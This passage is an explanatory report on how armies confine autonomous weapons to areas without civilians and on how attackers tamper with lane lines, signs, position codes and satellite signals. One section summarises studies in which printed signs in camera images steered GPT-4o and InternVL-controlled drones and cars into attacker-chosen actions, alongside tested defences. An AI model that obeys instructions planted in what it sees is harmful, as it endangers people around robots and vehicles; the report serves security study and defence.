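- have military personnel monitor it;
- record where the mines are, and clear them before leaving unless another state takes over responsibility.

Under the protocol, a triangular sign must measure at least 28 by 20 cm and be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border.

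An army may leave mines unfenced if they are designed to stop working by themselves. At least 90% of the mines laid must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 of those laid still works after 120 days. One advantage of a time limit over a fence is that it takes effect even if the army that laid the mines has gone.

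Fences often don't last after the army loses control of the ground. Under the protocol, an army doesn't have to maintain a fence if enemy action forces it out of the area, leaving the mines behind. Villagers take wire and posts for their own use, signs rust, and floods carry mines beyond the marked edge. Some people knowingly enter mined areas because they need the firewood or the field. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that marking and fencing were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians.

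Most states reached the same conclusion, and in 1997 they agreed a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether. The ICRC credits it with a vast decrease in the number of victims. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners for the ban, still counted 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of those whose status was known. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, so armies that use them still rely on restricting who enters the area.

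Several European states have recently left the ban on anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, as ThePrint noted in March 2026. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five still belong to Amended Protocol II, so its older duties to fence minefields apply to them again. A well-organised army can probably meet those duties along a guarded border in peacetime. But these countries want mines to slow an invasion, and an invader who captures a minefield also removes the people guarding its fence.

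### Zones, corridors and identification signals

Warships and air bases need weapons that react faster than people can. A missile flying at 300 m/s that appears over the horizon 20 km away reaches the ship in 67 seconds. A gun with a range of 2 km has less than seven seconds to hit it. Boulanin and colleagues report that militaries typically let a weapon fire by itself only when a human would be too slow.

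Airspace can't be fenced, so the military uses radio and published notices to declare a zone that civilian aircraft and ships must stay out of while the weapon is active. Friendly aircraft return along corridors with set heights and times. They also carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which replies to a coded radio signal. These measures serve much the same purpose as the permits and location units at a mine.

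Although a correct reply to an identification signal is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, failing to reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may have failed, or the aircraft may be an airliner that cannot answer military codes. The pilot may also have entered the zone without seeing the notice about it.

Even accurate information may not prevent a mistake. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing inside a civilian air corridor. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the climb correctly, but crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. Boulanin and colleagues use the case as an example of people trusting an automated system too little. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats beneath that corridor at the time, so nobody had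 separated the fighting from civilian traffic.

### The Tornado shot down in March 2003

On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry later established what information the Patriot's operators had.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence without ever seeing the aircraft.

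The system depended on the assumption that only a missile would approach in a way that matched the computer's criteria. But a jet coming in to land could also match them, because they were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just the ones Iraq might have used. The system also depended on every friendly aircraft's transponder responding, and the board thought a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's.

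A wider view of the airspace might have exposed the error, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The operators reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see all the nearby air traffic.

Patriots shot down a second friendly aircraft, a US Navy jet, ten days later. A US Defense Science Board task force later found that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a rare error was likely to kill somebody. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, testers would need around 60,000 error-free flights to show that the rate was lower than that.

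Human supervision didn't prevent either shootdown. Boulanin and colleagues attribute both to operators who, after long periods of passive monitoring, could not regain their understanding of the situation quickly enough. They quote a Patriot commander who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A second confirmation would have helped little in the Tornado's case, because the second person would have seen the same symbol. Narrower criteria and a data link to other units would have given the operators better reasons to hold fire.

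### Sentry guns beside cleared strips

A few armies have placed automatic gun turrets beside ground they closed to the public. South Korea has tested one, the SGR-A1, at the Demilitarized Zone, a strip about 4 km wide between the two Koreas. Few people enter the strip, so a sensor that detects a moving person produces few false alarms. But the sensor does not show why a person is there, and some North Koreans cross the strip to defect.

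Israel has mounted remotely operated guns along its fence with Gaza, and in 2009 it dropped leaflets warning people to stay at least 300 m away. Farmers still went in, because their fields were there. In its October 7, 2023 attack, Hamas used small drones to disable some of the guns.

Boulanin and colleagues found that sentry guns in use in 2020 could detect and track a person but left the decision to fire to a human. That division was sensible because the empty strip makes a person easy to detect but does almost nothing to reveal their intentions.

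### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues sort the ways of limiting an autonomous weapon into three kinds:

- **Control over the weapon.** The user restricts the types of target, the area, the running time and the size of the explosion, and can include a mechanism that switches the weapon off if it leaves its limits.
- **Control over the environment.** The user chooses a place without civilians, or keeps them out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones.
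- **Control through human supervision.** An operator watches the weapon and its surroundings, and can veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

They argue that armies would have to combine all three limits in any foreseeable case, because each has gaps. A weapon that attacks only tanks can still hit one whose crew is surrendering. If the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can supervise the weapon, so the other limits have to be stricter.

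How much an army can structure the environment depends on how predictable the place is, how well the army can observe and physically control it, and whether an adversary can interfere. All of these factors make the task easier on Amazon's warehouse floors and harder in a contested town.

Supervision also takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

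people needed = number of vehicles + number of payloads + 1 safety officer

One drone with one weapon needs three people by this formula, and ten such drones need 21. An army that buys drones because it is short of soldiers will be tempted to use far fewer people, which leaves each with more to watch.

### Are armies still keeping these weapons away from civilians?

In October 2025, the ICRC reported that armed forces used most autonomous weapons only where there were no civilians or civilian objects, or where measures such as barriers kept civilians out. The usual targets were missiles, radars and warships. Many of the weapons stayed in one place, and operators who could intervene supervised almost all of them, with the exception of mines.

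This finding is plausible for ship guns and for the systems that protect tanks from rockets. However, the paper doesn't count weapons or deployments, so "most" is an informed judgement rather than a measured share. The finding also helps the organisation campaign for a treaty by letting it present the limits it wants as ones armies already accept.

The same paper warned that the limits were at risk, as armies added AI to their targeting and developed offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. In its new summary, the March 2026 edition of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes a trend towards looser constraints on where armies use these weapons and against what.

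The war in Ukraine is the most important test. Many drones there have software that takes control for the last 500 m of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, and the software lets the drone finish its attack without it. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of ordinary drone attacks at 10–20% and that of drones that could guide themselves at around 70–80%.

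Most of these drones probably fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, so they don't contradict its finding. The ICRC excludes a drone if an operator has picked out a particular vehicle and the software only locks on to it. The exclusion is reasonable, since a human has judged that target in its surroundings. But at 100 km/h, the last 500 m take 18 seconds. A soldier can climb out of the vehicle and raise his hands in that time, and an operator who has lost the link cannot call off the strike.

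Autonomy is also spreading to earlier stages of an attack. Experts cited by the news agency RBC-Ukraine say operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator and humans to keep the decision to strike, but armies don't have to follow that forecast.

Outsiders can't easily check what happens in practice. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far a human was involved in a particular attack. Drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties recorded in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report that Mother Jones cites. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure doesn't show how many of the casualties they caused.

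An attacker can sometimes benefit from an environment that its enemy has structured. On June 1, 2025, for example, Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and hit bombers on the tarmac. Ukraine's security service said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. Bombers have distinctive shapes and a military purpose, and Russia had already fenced the bases and kept the public out.

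Few front-line positions are like that. Nobody has reliably emptied the villages and roads beside a trench, and an army cannot empty places it doesn't hold. The Red Cross's finding therefore accurately describes older defensive weapons but applies poorly to the drones that armies are now adding fastest.

### Why emptied ground does not stay empty

Civilians come back to emptied areas to feed animals, look for relatives or collect their belongings. The longer a weapon is active, the more likely it is that someone will enter. Suppose, as an invented example, that one civilian enters an area every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters is about 3% in 20 minutes, 18% in two hours and 91% in a day. Doubling the area would roughly double the rate of entry. Short running times and small areas therefore provide much of the protection, even when scouts have correctly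 reported that the ground is empty.

A moving front changes who is in the area. A weapon set to attack vehicles east of a river may be suitable in the morning but endanger its own side by evening. Refugees also often use the same roads as a retreating army. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon set to attack trucks of that shape could also hit a similar one full of fleeing civilians. A civilian truck taken over by soldiers is a lawful target only while they are using it.

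Removing every civilian from an area would still leave people whom the law protects. Soldiers who are wounded, unconscious or surrendering may not be attacked, and a soldier's status can change in seconds. A fence cannot keep these people out, because they were already inside as lawful targets, and the weapon itself may have wounded them moments earlier.

Recognising surrender is hard even for people. The law has no single agreed gesture for it, and some states treat a white flag as a request to talk rather than an offer to give up. To a sensor, a man bending to lay down his rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it.

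In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when a human activates the weapon. The commander therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it runs. The same judgement is needed even if, as some lawyers think, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, because nobody makes a fresh judgement at that moment.

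### What experts accept, and why armies want these weapons

SIPRI examined these disagreements using specific cases in January 2024. Government lawyers and advisers from six continents met other experts in Stockholm to discuss hypothetical loitering munitions that could search an area of 20 km² on their own (Bruun 2024, *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

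| Target | Setting | What participants concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks | No civilians, no radio link, up to two hours | Most accepted it |
| Pick-up trucks in military use | Civilians possibly present, no radio link | More than half would never allow attacks on such targets |
| Soldiers in trenches | No radio link, up to 20 minutes | Evenly divided |
| Civilians taking part in the fighting | Software judges intent from weapons and posture | All found it unacceptable |

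The results suggest that an empty area was enough for most participants only when the target was unlikely to change status. Most participants were specialists in the laws of war, so the discussion may have underplayed ethical and human-rights concerns.

The military case is strongest where radio links fail. A weapon that needs no link resists jamming and can enter places too dangerous for troops. In the trench scenario, the army could not use remotely controlled weapons, so the alternatives might have been an infantry assault or shelling. Some participants argued that a commander could lawfully judge the soldiers' status when activating the weapon if the time and area were tightly limited.

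The United States also opposes a rule that would confine these weapons to places without civilians. It argues that when a force defends itself against an attack in a populated area, an accurate autonomous weapon with a small warhead may endanger fewer civilians than an ordinary weapon. This objection is serious, because a blanket rule could lead a commander to use artillery instead. But the comparison depends on how often the autonomous weapon picks the wrong target in a crowded street, and tests on an empty range provide little evidence of that.

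The ICRC replies that commanders usually have more options. If another weapon would let a human warn civilians or cancel the strike, the existing duty to take precautions may require the commander to use it. Other critics object to automatic attacks on people wherever they take place. They argue that killing based on sensor data treats a person as an object, and that nobody has decided to kill that particular person. Emptying the area of civilians doesn't answer this objection, because it also applies to attacks on soldiers.

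### Treaty talks in late 2026

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only for a limited time, within a limited area and where no civilians are present. A human would have to be able to intervene as far as feasible, and a weapon without that option would have to destroy or disable itself.

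States have made slow progress towards such rules. According to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report includes elements of a possible agreement, but the group left open whether that agreement would be binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text that defines the weapons.

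The full CCW conference met in Geneva that November, ending on November 21, and gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains.

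The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding text. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberately delaying the talks, but that the US delegation looked for a compromise. In its account, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. More than 100 states wanted new law, and Ukraine and China were among those that supported a new protocol or were ready to.

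A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate a treaty. They could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for the 1997 mine ban, where no single country had a veto. But some of the largest makers of these weapons would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with mines. For now, the general laws of war apply, and they have no specific rule confining autonomous weapons to areas without civilians.

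### Widening the conditions step by step

Even an army that wanted to stay within tested conditions would find them hard to establish, because realistic weapons tests can kill people and simulations may leave out important factors. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Department of Defense, suggests copying how hospitals train surgeons. Trainees start with low-risk tasks under supervision and explain what they would do in harder cases before they are allowed to attempt them.

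For a military machine, the method has four steps:

1. Developers build all of its intended abilities, but testers approve only the least risky useful one.
2. The armed forces use the machine for that task under close supervision.
3. During real missions, the machine records what it would have done with the abilities that remain locked. Porter and colleagues call these "shadow" decisions.
4. Evaluators study the records and, if the results are good enough, approve the next ability, again under supervision.

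An uncrewed fighter might begin with reconnaissance, recording which enemy equipment it would have attacked electronically. Evaluators could later allow such attacks if a human approved each one. Separate safety software can also take control when the aircraft leaves a permitted area.

The main benefit is evidence from real surroundings, with their smoke, damaged vehicles and passing civilians. This addresses part of the problem that made the Patriot's classification criteria unsafe. Shadow records from a few weeks of ordinary air traffic could have shown how often a landing jet matched a missile's profile.

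The method's limits matter more in war than in a hospital. A surgeon's supervisor usually learns how the patient fared, but an evaluator may never find out whether the truck in a recording carried soldiers or a family. Shadow decisions also don't affect anything, so they provide no evidence about how people on the ground would react to an attack. To show with 95% confidence that a machine picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 decisions, evaluators need about 3,000 correct decisions in a row, under conditions like those in which it will operate. If the enemy changes its vehicles or tactics, some of that evidence no longer applies. Evaluators would then have to move the machine back to a lower-risk task, which an army at war may be unwilling to do.

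## Experiments in tampering with markers and signals

Anyone who can alter a marker has some influence over the machines that rely on it. In factories, warehouses and mines, markers fail mostly by accident, because dirt covers a code or nobody updates a map. In a contested setting, where someone gains from a machine's failure, that person may deliberately alter a marker in the way that does the most harm.

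An attacker can remove a marker, add a false one or move a real one. A machine that is programmed to read a marker at a known point, as a warehouse robot is with its next floor code, can stop safely if the marker is missing. But a car without a map of road signs has no record of which junctions should have stop signs, so it may drive past one that somebody has covered.

A false marker is harder to handle than a missing one, because there is no gap to trigger a stop. Moving a marker leaves a gap in the old place and creates a false marker in the new one, so a safe stop helps only if the machine reaches the gap before the false marker.

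False markers can also appear without an attacker. *GARL* (2023) describes a drone whose software looked for a printed square to land on. In a test over a lakeside lawn, the software misidentified a person in a black hoodie as the square.

### False lane lines

In 2019, stickers on the road made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was active. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the test, and CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* reports that it used three stickers.

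Tesla's Autopilot coped well with broken or partly hidden lane lines, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many of them. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, this strength made it more sensitive to some kinds of false marking. Warehouse scanners that repair damaged codes involve the same trade-off.

Tesla replied that the test was not a real-world concern, because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. This defense works only if the driver reacts before the car reaches oncoming traffic, and it doesn't apply to a robotaxi without a driver. The test did not show how often such stickers would work on other cars or roads.

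Later researchers disguised the false marking. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, used a patch that looks like a dirty road repair. A computer adjusted the pattern of dirt until lane-detection software misjudged the lane's position. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) explains that the attacker in this scenario can't touch the car or its software. The patch causes a detection error in the camera system that carries through to the steering.

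*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared such patches with simple false lines. The patches worked better, but the researchers considered false lines the more serious weakness because they are much easier to make. The paper also cites a test in which a drone misled a Tesla by projecting false lines onto a road at night, a method that leaves nothing behind for a road crew to find.

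The patch's designers optimised its pattern using the inner workings of the lane-detection model. Carmakers usually keep those secret, so an attacker would have to design the pattern on a different model and hope that it also works on the car.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled the camera system of one commercial car. The most thorough test since suggests that such results seldom carry over from one car to another. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published methods of hiding signs from cars, using four popular models from 2023 and 2024.

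Researchers put printed patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, so that a person could still read the sign but a car's sign-recognition software might not detect it. They designed the patterns using two publicly available recognition models, then drove each test car past the signs on the roof of a car park. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model. They ran each combination three times.

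In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, the tampering worked in all three runs. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

These results are reassuring, but limited. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. Three failures in a row are also weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three trials 5% of the time. And an average offers little reassurance to a carmaker whose own model misses stop signs.

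One likely reason the attacks failed is that three of the four cars store signs in memory. When the researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it and waited up to a minute, these three kept the sign in memory until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment the car could detect it. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks also failed on the car that did not store signs.

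Memory has the opposite effect on false signs, since a single detection is enough for the car to store one. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. The chances of success over the whole approach are

hiding a real sign = pⁿ

showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 50% and five chances, an attacker hides a real sign only 3% of the time but gets a false one accepted 97% of the time. The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so the low success rate of those attacks provides little evidence about false signs.

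### Misleading text and vision-language models

Some newer robots choose their next action using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Such a model can draw on general knowledge in situations that no engineer prepared it for. It can also read text in camera images, so a written sign may work as an instruction.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL. In one task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, and the attacker's sign was on the crowded roof. In another, a drone searched for a particular police car. In a third, the model chose a driving action based on street images. The researchers also put printed signs near a small robot car that should have stopped for an obstacle. The table shows how often each model made the decision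 the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving, street images | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign at the side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The first three rows cover images that the researchers had not used to design the signs, so an attacker would not need to know exactly what the camera will see. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled the driving model. In one robot-car example, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision in its written explanation but still told the car to go forward, because the sign suggested this was safe.

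GPT-4o was easier to mislead with text than InternVL, and Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading ability. If they are right, improving a model's perception can make it more vulnerable to such text. The altered traffic signs exploited quirks that differ between recognition models, whereas misleading text may work on any model that can read.

None of these tests used a commercial car or drone. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the model's task and instructions and could test signs on it beforehand. GPT-4o is old by late 2026, and its results don't show how well newer models resist such signs.

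Simple defences helped in a later test on a sorting robot. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 misleading texts and tried them with three arrangements of objects and three wordings of the user's command. A warning in the model's instructions was 75–100% effective, depending on the model. Verifying in two stages was 85–100% effective, and masking all text in the image before the model received it was 100% effective.

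Masking suits a robot that sorts objects by shape or colour, but a robot that reads labels would lose the information it needs. On a road, masking would also remove genuine warnings. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement in one edited street image and drove on past a "Road Closed" sign in another. The study's defence compares the text with the rest of the scene. For example, it rejects a sign that recommends a landing site if the camera shows people standing there.

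### Printed position codes

Field tests of tampering with the position codes that robots use are hard to find. The published work mostly discusses the risk and proposes defences. Li (2025), in *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*, considers forgery unlikely to be a problem in a closed warehouse, where the operator can regulate every code. This is plausible when the threat comes from outsiders, but a careless or hostile employee still has access to the warehouse floor.

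Li is more concerned about public places. In one example, roadside cameras read a code on the roof of a driverless bus and tell the bus where it is. A forged copy on another vehicle could make the system track the wrong one. Li proposes showing the code on an electronic screen, so that the bus can change it and send the new code to the cameras. If a forger copies each new code, the bus and cameras can be synchronized so that the cameras take the picture at the exact moment the code changes. Li gives no test results.

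A robot can also check whether a printed code belongs to its route. In *Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (2020), the robot converts each code into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with a stored list. The search takes a tenth to a hundredth as long as the image processing the robot must do anyway, although the method estimates position somewhat less accurately. The robot rejects invented codes, but a perfect copy of a genuine code has the same hash, so the robot must also check that the code is in the right place.

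*Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021) proposes markers that reflect ultraviolet or infrared light and are invisible to people. Forgers can't reproduce the markers' fine structure, but a robot would notice the difference only by examining a marker closely, so a forgery could still mislead it from a normal distance. The researchers therefore suggest that a dedicated robot regularly inspect the markers, but a forgery would stay in use until the next inspection.

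### Jamming and spoofing satellite signals

Satellite positioning works like a marker broadcast from space. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites and calculates its position from the differences. The signals travel 300 m in a millionth of a second, so even tiny timing errors can make the calculated position wrong. Aircraft, ships and driverless trucks in open-pit mines use these signals.

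The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), distinguishes two kinds of interference. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals so that the receiver can't use them, which has the same effect as removing a marker. Spoofing broadcasts counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position or time, misleading it as a false marker would. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, treats spoofing as the greater safety risk because flight crews usually notice jamming at once but may not notice a false position.

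Both are possible because the genuine signals are so weak. *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives measurements by six countries around the Baltic. The interfering signals were between ten times and 100 million times as strong as the satellite signals.

Interference from Russian territory affected 122,607 flights in those countries' airspace from January to April 2025. In April it affected 27.4% of flights, compared with about 7.5% in May 2024. Confirmed spoofing was much rarer in ICAO's published figures. A transmitter in Rostov, in southern Russia, gave 293 flights false positions between November 2024 and February 2025, often showing them flying in a circle around the city.

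Interference has since fallen in parts of the region. Latvia's air traffic service recorded 848 cases from January to October 2026, 27.7% fewer than a year earlier, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). The service had recorded only 26 in all of 2022. Losses of satellite positioning among airlines in IATA's data programme rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025.

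Ships also face signal interference. On March 11, 2026, during the conflict around the Strait of Hormuz, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours, affecting several hundred ships and other maritime assets. Interference had dropped by early May, but new attacks brought more. Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) describes tracking data that placed about 120 ships on land near Abu Dhabi, apparently moving at almost 50 knots (93 km/h) without changing position.

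Aviation has coped with GPS interference mainly because it kept its older equipment. On November 9, 2026, probable jamming over the Netherlands and neighbouring areas affected about 80 aircraft for roughly 20 minutes, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026). It disrupted satellite-guided approaches to Schiphol airport, and seven aircraft reported problems. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that all seven landed safely using alternative systems.

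The effects can outlast the interference. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner at 800 km/h covers 400 km in that time, so it may reach its destination without satellite positioning even if there is no interference there. False positions can also trigger terrain alarms that tell pilots to climb when there is no mountain ahead. Crews who get many false alarms may be slower to act on a real one.

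### What the defences cost

Guarding a site protects every marker in it, but staff and machines lose time. *Wearable camera-based human absolute localization in large warehouses* (2020) describes automated warehouses where the whole system has to shut down before anyone enters, even to pick up a dropped item. If 200 robots stop for ten minutes, the warehouse loses about 33 robot-hours. A highway authority can't fence off every sign, and nobody can guard the airspace through which satellite signals travel. In July 2025, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave Russia 30 days to report what it had done about interference with these signals and received no reply.

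A machine can instead compare the marker with a map. Most of the ships that appeared on land near Abu Dhabi would fail this check, since a chart shows no water there. EASA looks for consecutive positions that would require a physically impossible speed. These checks are easy to run, but they catch only large errors. A false position that drifts by one metre per second is 600 m off after ten minutes without implying an impossible speed. Someone also has to keep the map current, or the machine will reject genuine new signs.

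Other sensors can catch smaller errors, but operators have to buy and maintain them. EASA wants air traffic services to keep their ground-based radio beacons and landing systems working, although satellites could do much of the same job on an ordinary day. JMIC advises ships to check their position against radar distances and visual bearings, and to put more people on the bridge in narrow waters. On a ship with a small crew, the extra bridge duty means less rest for the crew or higher wage costs.

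Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a signal. Europe's Galileo satellites, for instance, add cryptographic data that a forger can't produce in advance, but receivers need new software or equipment to use it. Authentication doesn't prevent jamming, and a forger may be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which changes the arrival times without altering the message. Li's electronic codes similarly depend on a screen, power and a secure radio link, any of which can fail, while a printed code only needs cleaning.

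Remembering earlier sightings of signs needs little extra hardware and helps when someone covers a sign as a car approaches, but the car also remembers false signs. Requiring several detections before storing a sign would make false signs harder to plant but real ones easier to hide. Designers have to decide which error is more dangerous for each type of sign. Missing a stop sign can cause a collision at a junction, and obeying a false one on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision.

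### When one act of tampering misleads every source

Cross-checking works best when the sources fail for different reasons. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of misleading a marker reader and the same chance of misleading a second sensor. If the two failures are independent, the chance of misleading both is one in 100. If half of the attempts that mislead the reader also mislead the second sensor, that chance rises to one in 20.

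Navigation sources that seem independent can fail together. Interference around the Baltic covered the main frequencies of the American, European, Russian and Chinese satellite systems, so one transmitter could disrupt a receiver that uses all four. IATA therefore recommends weighing the higher cost of such receivers against how well they resist interference across the whole frequency range. Many aircraft also combine satellite positions with those from motion sensors for accuracy, and EASA warns that spoofing can shift this combined position. The motion sensors are an independent check only if the system also keeps a position estimate that never uses satellite data.

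A drone might check its satellite position by using a camera to track visible features of its surroundings, but cameras can be misled too. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) projected video into the view of drones that navigate this way and misdirected them (*Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*). Misleading both systems would still be harder than misleading one, because an attacker would need two separate methods. If a drone uses the same camera to read a printed marker and to check it, a single projection might mislead both steps.

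Comparing two sources can reveal an error without showing which source is wrong. If a floor code and a robot's wheel count disagree, the robot needs a third source to identify the error, or it has to stop. An attacker who only wants to cause delay can exploit this by making the sources disagree. In a warehouse, a worker can fix the code and restart the robot. But a robotaxi that stops at a junction may block an ambulance, and an aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs a backup good enough to land with.

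Checking a marker brings back some of the recognition work that the marker saved. A warehouse robot can reject a misplaced code by counting wheel turns, which requires no recognition. But a car checking a "Road Closed" sign has to recognise cones, barriers, workers and the traffic ahead. Confirming a closure is still easier than discovering one, since the sign narrows what the car has to look for. However, if the car has to be safe when the sign is false or missing, its maker has to test it on nearly everything it would meet on a road without signs.
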